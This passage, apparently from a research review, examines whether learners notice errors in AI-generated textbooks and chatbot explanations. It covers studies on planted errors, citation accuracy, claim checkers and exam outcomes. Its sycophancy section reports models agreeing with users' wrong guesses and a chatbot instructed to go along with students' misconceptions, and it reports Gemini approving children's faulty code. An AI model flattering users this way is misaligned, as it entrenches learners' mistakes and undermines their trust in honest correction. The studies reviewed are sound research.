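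### When the source is too thin or too narrow

A rewrite can preserve only the content that the source contains. *Slide2Text* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that turns lecture slides into a textbook. Slides often consist of headings and fragments, so the model has to write most of the explanations. The system fills the gaps with passages from academic papers and Google results, which the lecturer may never have seen. The slides determine the topics, but much of the text is closer to generation from scratch. Zhou tried the system on one set of 39 slides at a Japanese university and planned a trial with students, but reports no results from it.

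A summary can also be a poor source because it may make a result seem too strong. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that the student should upload her whole chapter, not just the summary at the end.

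A source can also be detailed but narrow. For a medieval literature course at the University of California, Los Angeles, Professor Zrinka Stahuljak and the company Kudu used AI to produce a textbook from her own course materials. Stahuljak edited the result, a check that a student rewriting a chapter alone doesn't have. The book costs $25, while students who took the course earlier had to spend nearly $200 on anthologies and other texts.

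Hollis Robbins, an English professor at the University of Utah, told Inside Higher Ed that restricting the book to these materials may be "doing a disservice for students in the AI era", who will have to deal with everything available. Stahuljak replied that her students could still use ChatGPT or any other tool, and that traditional textbooks are self-contained too.

That is a good answer if the alternative is an ordinary textbook by one author, but it is less convincing for an anthology, where students read many writers in their own words. A model that retells those writers in a single style may get every fact right and still remove much of what a literature student came to read.

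Personalisation can also narrow a text. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that too much of it could limit the perspectives students encounter. If every example in the psychology student's chapter is about sleep, she may not recognise a t-test problem about reaction times in the exam.

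## Do learners notice when an explanation is wrong?

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing a model's text with an answer key, a database or a source they had read closely. A student has to notice errors without that help, often in a subject she has only begun to learn. To measure how often learners notice errors, researchers plant some in explanations and record how learners respond.

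### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

One of these experiments closely matches the psychology student's situation. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics being studied. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, solved practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They could also use an online textbook and search the web. A button under each reply let them report a problem, and they could earn a small bonus for doing so.

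Participants had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an announcement from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Unnoticed errors also harmed learners' belief in their own ability (self-efficacy), presumably because beginners who follow a wrong explanation and then fail blame themselves.

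Learners can notice an error without reporting it, so the 15% figure may underestimate how many noticed. The accuracy figures give a rough upper limit. If the learners who were not misled did as well as the error-free group, at about 63%, and everyone else got the affected problems wrong, an average of 27.5% means that 27.5/63, or 44%, were not misled. The share is smaller if some of the others found the right answer anyway. Even on these generous assumptions, the errors misled more than half of the learners.

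The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain some of the gap, though 30 points is a lot to explain that way. The study also measured the harm from an error about exactly what a problem tests, not the average harm from studying with a chatbot. Errors can be much rarer in practice. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted for pupils in UK classrooms and flagged five as factually wrong.

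People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered accuracy on the practice problems more among women and among people who knew less about the subject. The study had 177 participants, so these subgroup results are less certain than the overall result, but the effect of prior knowledge is what one would expect.

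### Why they did not check

Many participants checked a reply only if it seemed to conflict with something they already knew. This works well for an expert, but a student who hasn't learned what the standard error is will see no conflict when a reply defines it as the spread of individual scores.

Learners are even less likely to notice a model's mistake when it is one that students tend to make themselves. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, gave 70 multiple-choice questions from a university course to several models and to students. When GPT-5.2 got a question wrong, it picked the students' most popular wrong option about 56% of the time, averaged over twelve versions of the prompt. Some overlap is inevitable with four options per question, but the model may well confirm a misconception that a student shares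 with many others.

Other participants in the statistics experiment assumed that the chatbot, whose replies were fluent and confident, knew better than they did. People who trusted it less reported its errors more often. A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), also mentions cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains as possible reasons that learners miss errors. To check a reply, a learner has to find the right page of the textbook, understand it and compare it with the reply while trying to finish a problem.

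Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time, and introduce them when students know the basics and are revising. A student using a study tool could follow that advice by reading the chapter first and asking questions later. The advice is much harder to follow with a generated textbook, because most people would want one to learn a subject from the beginning.

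Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who were learning algebra from a tutoring system with a cartoon fox. Pupils who read that the fox could make mistakes asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 among pupils who were only told to read its messages carefully. Both groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same amount of time. All the hints were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helps pupils notice wrong ones.

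### A trial in which wrong feedback seemed to help

A randomised trial reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. The researchers gave 252 learners twelve maths problems on an online tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, a second received feedback with errors in half of the messages, a third received feedback with errors in every message, and a fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

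The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly, and both improved more than the group without feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent more time on the problems than those without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners judged it to be, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. The trial's abstract is inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one passage, the group with only wrong feedback rated it as more useful than the other two groups did, but according to a later one, usefulness ratings fell as errors increased.

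Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. This is plausible because earlier research cited by Nagashima and colleagues found that students can understand a topic better if they correct faulty solutions as well as study good ones.

The group with errors in half of its feedback fits this explanation less well, since the abstract reports no significant improvement for it. Learners may soon notice that a tutor is always wrong but keep trusting one that is right half the time. If so, they would find it even harder to notice errors from a modern chatbot, which is right far more often. But with about 63 learners per group, the difference may also be due to chance.

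The two experiments made different comparisons, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that did not. Steinbach and colleagues' clearest result comes from comparing faulty feedback with no feedback. Faulty feedback could easily be better than none and still much worse than accurate feedback. A message with one wrong step may also contain a useful method, which would help on the final test.

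The studies probably also differed in the kinds of error they involved. A learner can catch a calculation mistake by redoing the calculation, but can't check the definition of a standard error that way. If the maths platform showed learners the right answers, as many tutoring systems do, they could also tell that an explanation was wrong when it ended in a different answer. Li and colleagues' result is more relevant to someone learning statistics from a chatbot that makes occasional conceptual errors.

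### When a model's answer replaces the student's own

Researchers can study whether learners notice errors without planting any, if the model makes enough mistakes of its own. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either Python or game theory in a single session. Two thirds, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment. GPT-4o got almost all the Python questions right but was much less reliable on the harder game-theory questions.

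In one case from the logs, a game-theory student had entered the right answer, asked GPT-4o, received a wrong answer and changed hers to match. Overall, students corrected GPT-4o's wrong answers most often on easy questions and much less often on medium and hard ones. Even on easy questions, most corrections matched a right answer that GPT-4o gave later, so students may have just asked again. On hard questions, they almost never worked out the correction themselves.

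Of the 125 game-theory students who used GPT-4o, Yi and colleagues classed 24 as having corrected its errors. These students got better marks in the exam, which everyone took without GPT-4o. That may be because correcting errors taught them something, or because stronger students are better at spotting errors. Across both courses, students with access to GPT-4o became less worried about inaccurate answers than students without it.

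Yi and colleagues also gave the assignment to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2026. Newer models did clearly better on the harder game-theory questions, so a student today would have fewer errors to catch, though still some.

Stamatakis and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's answers changes what students answer. They gave master's students in two courses a short multiple-choice test and randomly chose some of them to see GPT-4o's answers and explanations, including wrong ones. The table shows first-attempt scores and combines the two groups that saw no answers.

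| Course | GPT-4o's own score | Students without its answers | Students shown its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 90% | 80% (26 students) | 85% (10 students) |
| Computer vision | 84% | 93% (25 students) | 86% (9 students) |

In both courses, the students who saw the answers had scores closer to GPT-4o's. They scored higher in visual data analysis, where GPT-4o did better than the average student, and lower in computer vision, where it did worse. The main statistical tests found no significant effects, and with groups this small the pattern could be due to chance. A third group in each course saw the answers only on a second attempt. In visual data analysis, 7 of the 11 students in this group improved, while in computer vision none of the 9 improved and 2 got worse.

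If the pattern is real, it also explains why beginners trust chatbots. A current model is almost certainly better at introductory statistics than the psychology student, so she will usually benefit from adopting its answer. This habit harms her only in the few cases where the model is wrong, but she can't easily tell which those are.

### Obvious errors and convincing ones

Some errors are easier to spot than others. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on 70 students' answers in a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 had the lecturer's correct solutions, but 167 of its comments (7%) contained an error. The researchers counted even single mistranslated words as errors.

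About 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of those on right answers, so the students who most needed help were the most likely to get a faulty comment.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into those that students would probably notice and those they probably wouldn't. In ten comments, GPT-4 rejected an answer of 0.3021 euros because the solution gave it as 30 cents. In another, it added birds and fish to a table about cats and dogs. Errors like these are annoying, but most students would notice them.

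The convincing errors are more worrying. One exercise used a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to estimate household spending on holidays. One variable was 1 if a household had children and 0 if it didn't, but in 30 comments GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. If the formula subtracts 200 euros for this variable, the prediction for a family with three children should be 200 euros lower than for a childless one, but a student who believed GPT-4 would subtract 600. The explanation sounds right, and it would be right if the variable counted children. In 14 other comments, GPT-4 showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic, a measure of how strongly two categories are related, and explained a different one.

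The researchers made this division by their own judgement and did not test which errors students noticed. In a survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful. They may well have been right, since most of it was correct, but students' satisfaction is not evidence that explanations are free of errors.

Even an error that a student notices may waste her time if the chatbot keeps repeating it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who had to fix faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot replied that the code had no fault, so the exercise had no solution. Other students got replies that contradicted the automatic test results. A beginner then has to decide whether to believe the exercise or the chatbot. The psychology student would face the same choice if her chatbot's answers contradicted those at the back of her textbook.

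### Models that agree with the student

Students often include their own guess in a question. The psychology student might ask, "So a p-value of 0.03 means there's a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, right?" It doesn't, but language models tend to agree with what users say even when it is wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too agreeable.

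Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested how suggesting an answer changes a model's response, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions and no students. Arvin put each question to five OpenAI models, sometimes on its own and sometimes with a remark such as "Is it…?" followed by a right or wrong option. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly when the message contained no guess. Mentioning a wrong answer lowered this by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by almost as much. On one question, the model gave the correct option a probability of 64% without a suggestion, but gave a wrong option a probability of 99% when the message suggested it.

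The model was therefore least reliable for the students who most needed correcting. When a student asks whether her answer is right, a second opinion that shifts towards her guess is much less useful.

Wording affected larger models less. The gap between the most and least helpful wording was about 30 points for GPT-4.1 nano but only 8 for GPT-4o. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the user had mentioned on 6.2% of questions, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. The models had to reply with a single letter, without explaining their reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

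Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied how this kind of agreement affects learners. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with help from a different chatbot based on GPT-4.1. They instructed one chatbot to go along with the student's ideas. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected misconceptions.

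Students achieved an average of 49% of the improvement possible from fully repairing the faulty program with the correcting chatbot, and 5% with the agreeable one. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant. The students also rated their confidence in twelve statements about the task before and after using each chatbot. The correcting chatbot made them less confident in false beliefs, while the agreeable one had no significant effect on those beliefs.

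Only seven of the 24 students described a difference in how much the two chatbots agreed with them. On average, students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed their poorer result with the agreeable chatbot on their own uninformed questions. Correction did not always work either. When a chatbot correctly told another student that their program was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely to handle new ones, the student ignored this and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

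The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast between ordinary chatbots. Few developers instruct a chatbot to agree with mistakes, and few chatbots get the help that both of these got from another model, which used the correct solutions to work out what each student had misunderstood. The result shows how much sycophancy can harm learning when it occurs, but not how often it occurs.

It is harder to say how much current models do this. Arvin's models are from 2024 and 2025, so the 15-point effect shouldn't be applied to today's. Newer research still finds chatbots approving wrong work. *EduWild* (2026) classifies the ways classroom chatbots fail, which include confirming a student's wrong derivative. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children solved tasks in Scratch, a visual programming language, while Gemini followed on their screens. In the classroom part of the study,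 Gemini missed the child's mistake in 371 (67%) of the 555 coded items that involved one. It told one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they were not. Gemini may have misread the screen, so this is evidence that chatbots still approve wrong work, but not that they do so to please the student.

### Is it easier to notice errors with a source text?

None of these experiments compared answers grounded in a source text with text generated from scratch. A student can check answers about her own chapter against the chapter, but the participants in Li and colleagues' experiment had a textbook, a search engine and a financial incentive, and still missed most of the errors. Citations that open the right paragraph would have made checking quicker, and might have raised the 15%. They wouldn't help when the cited paragraph agrees with a wrong answer, as with the t-test rule on page 210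 whose condition is on page 270, or the lecturer's slip about p-values.

A source text can also reduce the number of errors that a student has to notice. When Stamatakis and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the relevant lecture slides, the average share of their 70 questions that it got completely right rose from 58% to 85%. They chose the slides by hand, so this is a best case that excludes failures to find the right slides. Mistral 7B, a small model, did worse with the slides, falling from 29% to 23%.

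A student reading a textbook that a language model wrote from memory has no source text to check it against. If the book contained 60 false claims and she noticed 15% of them, she would find nine and believe the other 51. These numbers are only illustrative, since some of the false claims would be trivial and she would not be paid to look for them.

One advantage of a generated book is that a finished chapter can't change to suit the reader's guess. Sycophancy becomes a risk when she asks follow-up questions, or when her original request contains a misconception. In grounded answering she asks questions all the time, and the source text may not prevent sycophancy. Bo and colleagues' agreeable chatbot had a description of each student's misconceptions and still went along with them. A reader can lower the risk by asking a question, such as what a p-value of 0.03 means, without first offering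 her own interpretation.

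## How can a learner check what the model wrote?

In Li and colleagues' statistics experiment, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, so a student shouldn't count on noticing errors as she reads and needs checks that work even when an answer looks right. Most research on such checks measures how well models and software perform, but two experiments tested people, one on the design of chatbots and one on teaching people where models fail.

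### What a citation can show

Citations are the main way to check answers grounded in a source text. Learners seldom open them, but when the psychology student does, she can ask whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the answer is complete, and whether the book is right. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health information, a displayed citation often shows only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

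Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) by giving NotebookLM and two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. For each article, the tool had to copy a supporting quotation and give its page number. A script then searched the PDFs for the quotations.

| Tool | Quotations given | Word for word | Word for word and on the stated page |
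|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 42 |

NotebookLM's other seven quotations came from the right articles, but the tool had dropped or changed words without marking the changes. Its wrong page numbers matter less when a student can click through to the passage than when she copies the reference into her notes. In a separate task, where the tools wrote essays about the articles, NotebookLM used only two direct quotations, both with wrong references. One of them came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, not from the article.

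A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *SourceCheckup* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) automatically compares medical answers with the sources they cite. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that 50–90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three open-weight models answered unsolved biomedical questions. A judge model examined 4,649 of their citations to real papers and trials, and rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong work. A second judge put the share of wrong works at 10.6%. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80% among AI search and research tools. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey,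 cites a much lower error rate, with about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported.

These rates vary partly because the questions differ in difficulty and a single statement can make a whole response fail. They also come mostly from models that choose their own sources. A student who uploads one chapter gives the tool an easier task, but she may lose this advantage if she imports a long research report that a model wrote. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test in which factual support fell by about 42% as research tools went from taking 2 actions, such as searches, to taking 150.

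Hagar and colleagues advise checking who made a claim and whether the document argues for it or only mentions it. In their test, faulty NotebookLM responses contained an average of three errors each, so a student who finds one unsupported statement should check the rest of that answer more carefully.

She can't tell from the cited passage whether the answer is complete. To find the missing condition for the t-test, she has to look up "t-test" in the index or search the whole file, and even that may fail if the author uses another term.

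A citation also doesn't show that the source is right. One of the essays about the Spanish plume described it as a warm, moist layer, as do several of the articles, but the original definition is warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. A reader who followed the citations could have found the same mistake in print. Experts on the subject caught it, along with a statement that a warm current of air brought cooler air.

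A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage. *ProvenAI* (2026) tests this by removing a document and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model may have drawn on its memory or on another passage. The student can try this by removing her chapter and repeating the question. The result may indicate where the answer came from, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true.

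### Asking a second model to check

A program can split an answer into claims and ask a second model whether the source supports each one. Leung and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum of terms. The claim cites an OpenStax calculus book, which is relevant because it covers Taylor series. But the book defines them as infinite sums, so the claim fails.

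In one test, eight models checked 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. On average, the models rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the source supported, depending on the model. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per check as the cheapest, yet the differences in their scores for judging support could be due to chance.

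False alarms are a bigger problem when most claims are correct. Suppose the student checks 100 claims about her chapter, of which 95 are supported and 5 are not. A checker that rejects 90% of the unsupported claims and 18% of the supported ones will raise about 22 alarms, but only 4 or 5 will be real. The test was deliberately hard, so she might see fewer false alarms with an ordinary chapter, but she would still have to open the passages herself.

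The checker also has to be given the right part of the document. In *Fast and Faithful* (March 2026), Liu, He and colleagues presented a fast checker that reads up to 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words) and marks the unsupported words in an answer. They tested it on answers about documents (stories, articles and government reports) averaging 17,500 tokens, after inserting unsupported statements into half of the answers. The checker found 55% of the unsupported material, while a model limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%. The 8,000-token limit cut off part of the text in 95% of cases.

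The longer model therefore still missed 45%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found (recall, R) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P), was 0.50. If both scores count the same units, the precision was

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.50 × 0.55) / (1.10 − 0.50) ≈ 0.46

so more than half of what it marked was in fact supported. On short documents, it did slightly worse than an existing checker with the 8,000-token limit.

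The new checker could take in an 8,000-word chapter but not a 200,000-word textbook. Even a checker that could read the whole textbook would pass the incomplete answer about the t-test, because the textbook supports every statement in that answer. The student could instead ask a model with a large context window to list the conditions in the book that the answer leaves out, then look up each one.

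### Checking a book without a source text

For a generated book, the student has to find other evidence, and different methods catch different errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the book's code | Commands that don't exist, code that crashes | Code that runs but uses the wrong method |
| Recomputing a worked answer | Arithmetic mistakes, wrong entries in the answer key | A wrong formula, if the student uses it too |
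| Asking the model several times | Guessed names, dates and references | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| Searching for sources afterwards | Invented references, facts that reliable pages contradict | False claims that other pages repeat |
| Comparing with a published text | Wrong definitions, missing topics and conditions | Errors in both texts, topics that the published text doesn't cover |

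Calculations are a good place to start because a computer can check them independently of the book. In the earlier sleep exercise, recomputing t with the generated book's wrong definition just gives the answer key's −0.5 again. But if the student enters 25 sleep times with the same mean and standard deviation into a statistics package and runs its built-in t-test, she will get the correct −2.5. If she asks the chatbot to write the code, the code should call the built-in test, because code that uses the book's formula would repeat the mistake.

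Asking the same question several times works best as a check when the model is guessing. A model that doesn't know a researcher's birthday will probably give different dates in separate chats. Researchers can also expose invented references by asking repeatedly who wrote an article and seeing whether the names change. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites an experiment in which indirect questions of this kind reduced the rate of false references by 20–30%, though the models were GPT-4 and older.

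A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it each time a student asks. Suppose it gives the same wrong definition 90% of the time. If the student asks five times and the answers are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five will contain the mistake and a 99% chance that most of them will. In Lin and Cho's dermatology test, NotebookLM's repeated answers agreed closely when it had the study notes, but it got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Asking a different company's model is somewhat better, but it may share the mistake because developers train their models on much of the same text.

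A search for supporting sources helps only if the pages it finds are reliable. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, 71.4–86.3% of the sources that several chat assistants cited were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another study the survey cites, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as written by AI. Such detectors make mistakes, but the figure suggests a real risk that one model's error will seem to confirm another's. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore distinguishes between support from credible sources and support from unreliable ones. A student can do the same by looking for a textbook or a university course page, and by searching for the topic, since searching for the generated book's exact sentence tends to bring up pages that agree with it.

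### An automatic audit of two textbooks

Checking a whole book claim by claim would take a student far too long. *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, 2026) describes AI Textbook Auditor, a system that does the first pass. It divides a PDF into chapters and gives each chapter to two agents, which are language models with specific instructions. One agent checks factual claims, using web search for history and other humanities and the model's memory for technical subjects. The other looks for faulty code, wrong definitions and contradictions. A third agent discards findings that look like false alarms, and a person reviews the rest. A separate module checks grammar.

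The researchers tried the system on two published Romanian school textbooks. In the 283-page computing book, it reported 56 possible errors. An expert confirmed 35 of them (62.5%), called 13 debatable and rejected 8. All 18 findings about programming syntax were right, but the expert confirmed only 8 of the 18 supposed contradictions. The model's confidence scores were little help in telling correct findings from incorrect ones because they overlapped a lot, averaging 0.62 for the correct findings and 0.43 for the incorrect ones.

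One confirmed error was a definition of a perfect number as one whose prime divisors add up to their product. The book's example was 6, which equals both 1 + 2 + 3 and 2 × 3. But 1 is not prime, and a perfect number is one that equals the sum of all its divisors except itself. The book's definition fails for the next perfect number, 28, whose prime divisors, 2 and 7, add up to 9 and multiply to 14. A student who had seen only the example of 6 might well accept the definition.

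The system could also compare distant parts of a book. In one case that Cristescu and colleagues describe, a table defined a valley and another table listed two sets of heights that both fell and then rose, but only one set was labeled a valley. The system applied the definition from the first table and reported the inconsistency. This kind of comparison could help find symbols or definitions that change between chapters of a generated textbook.

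In the 131-page history and social sciences book, the system reported 72 findings: 49 about grammar, 14 about bias or nuance, 4 about conflicts with international views of history and 5 about factual errors. For instance, it detected that the book had misspelled the names of the Nobel laureates Banting and Macleod. No expert has validated these findings.

Cristescu and colleagues did not measure how many errors the system missed, and the judge may have discarded some real ones. They also had an expert review the findings, which the psychology student would not have. If she audited her custom book with the model that wrote it, the audit might not flag the model's own misconceptions, especially in a technical subject, where the system doesn't search the web. She could still use the findings as a list of passages to check against a published book.

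### Can a chatbot's design make learners check?

Li and colleagues followed their quasi-experimental study of planted errors with another on prevention. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, they tested two changes to a chatbot for science and technology students: shorter replies and wording that always expressed uncertainty.

Learners noticed more logical errors when replies were shorter, but they did not consult other resources more often. This makes sense if shorter arguments are easier to follow, because a learner can find a gap in the reasoning without leaving the chat. Following the reasoning won't show her that a definition is wrong, even in a short reply.

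Learners adopted fewer wrong answers with the uncertain chatbot, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every reply can make a learner more cautious, but it doesn't help her decide which replies to doubt. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If it always sounds unsure, each reply still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it instead sounded unsure in 60% of its wrong replies and 10% of its right ones, 40% of the unsure replies would be wrong, compared with about 5% of the others, so the learner would know which replies to check most carefully.

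Li and colleagues suggest making the signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A student who rejects a wrong answer but has nothing to replace it with may avoid a misconception but still not learn the concept.

### Teaching people where models fail

People can also be taught which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. An earlier study found that such lessons did not improve people's accuracy when they answered questions with GPT-3.5's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, since someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone. They instead measured whether people could predict the model's failures.

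Twenty participants, recruited from doctoral students in language technology and their friends, decided for each of 20 questions whether they would use the model. They then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was statistically significant. The study had no group that repeated the questions without reading the descriptions, so some of the gain could come from practice.

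The lesson did not help with every subject. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths but fell from 50% to 31% for high-school statistics. The researchers think participants applied some descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. With so few questions per subject, one or two unusual questions may explain the lower score for statistics. Still, a student who has read that "models are bad at maths" could easily distrust a correct explanation of variance and trust an invented reference.

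Such lessons also go out of date as models improve, because fewer of the errors fall into groups that a learner could memorise. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. More general advice, such as checking references and obscure details first, may last longer.

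### The same concept, checked both ways

Suppose the student wants to understand a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for a population mean. Her study tool answers from her textbook that the interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and cites page 188. She checks the answer in four steps:

1. She opens the citation and finds the formula on page 188.
2. She reads the whole paragraph and sees that the formula is for large samples, a condition that the tool left out.
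3. She searches the book for "confidence interval" and finds on page 194 that a sample of 25 needs 2.06 instead of 1.96.
4. She compares both rules with a second textbook, which agrees.

She has not ruled out a further condition that the author describes in other words, such as the need for a random sample. Both textbooks could also share a mistake, though that is unlikely for such a standard topic.

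Her generated book has no page to open. It states that 25 students slept an average of 7.0 hours with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the interval runs from 6.61 to 7.39 hours and there is a 95% chance that the true mean lies within it. She takes these steps:

1. She recomputes the interval with the book's formula: 7.0 ± 1.96 × 0.2 again gives 6.61 to 7.39.
2. She enters matching data into a statistics package and gets 6.59 to 7.41. The small difference leads her to the rule for small samples.
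3. She asks the model in three new chats what the 95% means. All three answers repeat the book's interpretation, which tells her only that the model is consistent.
4. She looks up the topic in a published textbook. It explains that if researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular interval is right.

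She could find the wrong multiplier by calculation, but she needed the published book to find the wrong interpretation. She has checked only one paragraph and still doesn't know what else the generated chapter leaves out. In a whole book she would have to choose what to check, perhaps starting with definitions, formulas and the most specialised pages. For this topic, at least, she has now found a published text she could have uploaded at the start.

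## Do students learn more from model-written explanations?

Even if the psychology student has checked everything her study tool wrote about confidence intervals and found it correct, she may still be unable to calculate one in the exam. People remember material better when they recall and apply it themselves, and a student who reads a clear explanation may skip that effort. Researchers therefore have to measure learning separately from the accuracy of the explanations, by testing what students can do without the model.

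According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies, found that language model use was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement. But Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues point out in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (2026) that participants in several experiments could use the model during the final test. Those scores show what a student and a model can do together. Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, notes that many of the studies in one meta-analysis were very small, some with only nine people per group.

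Researchers often express gains in standard deviations so they can compare results from different tests. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

The best-known warning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In autumn 2023, the study tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

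The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. The first had no chatbot, the second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints. All pupils could consult their notes and textbook while practising. The table shows average scores out of 100, based on the effects estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

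| Group | Practice, with the chatbot if they had one | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half, but its users then scored 17% lower in the exam than pupils who had never had a chatbot. Because the control group's average was low, that 17% is a difference of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

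GPT Base was often wrong. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, only 51% of the replies were correct. Bastani and colleagues found that its errors in reasoning lowered practice scores, but found no evidence that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems, where scores should have suffered most if the errors had misled pupils. In the statistics experiment, by contrast, planted errors clearly hurt learners.

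The model's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught the slips more easily. The researchers conclude that pupils were mostly copying. The pupils did not think they had learned less.

GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would get almost all of these problems right. Pupils would then copy better answers, but there is little reason to think they would learn more from them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in learning between studies that used older versions of ChatGPT and those that used newer ones.

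### What the tutor version had in its prompt

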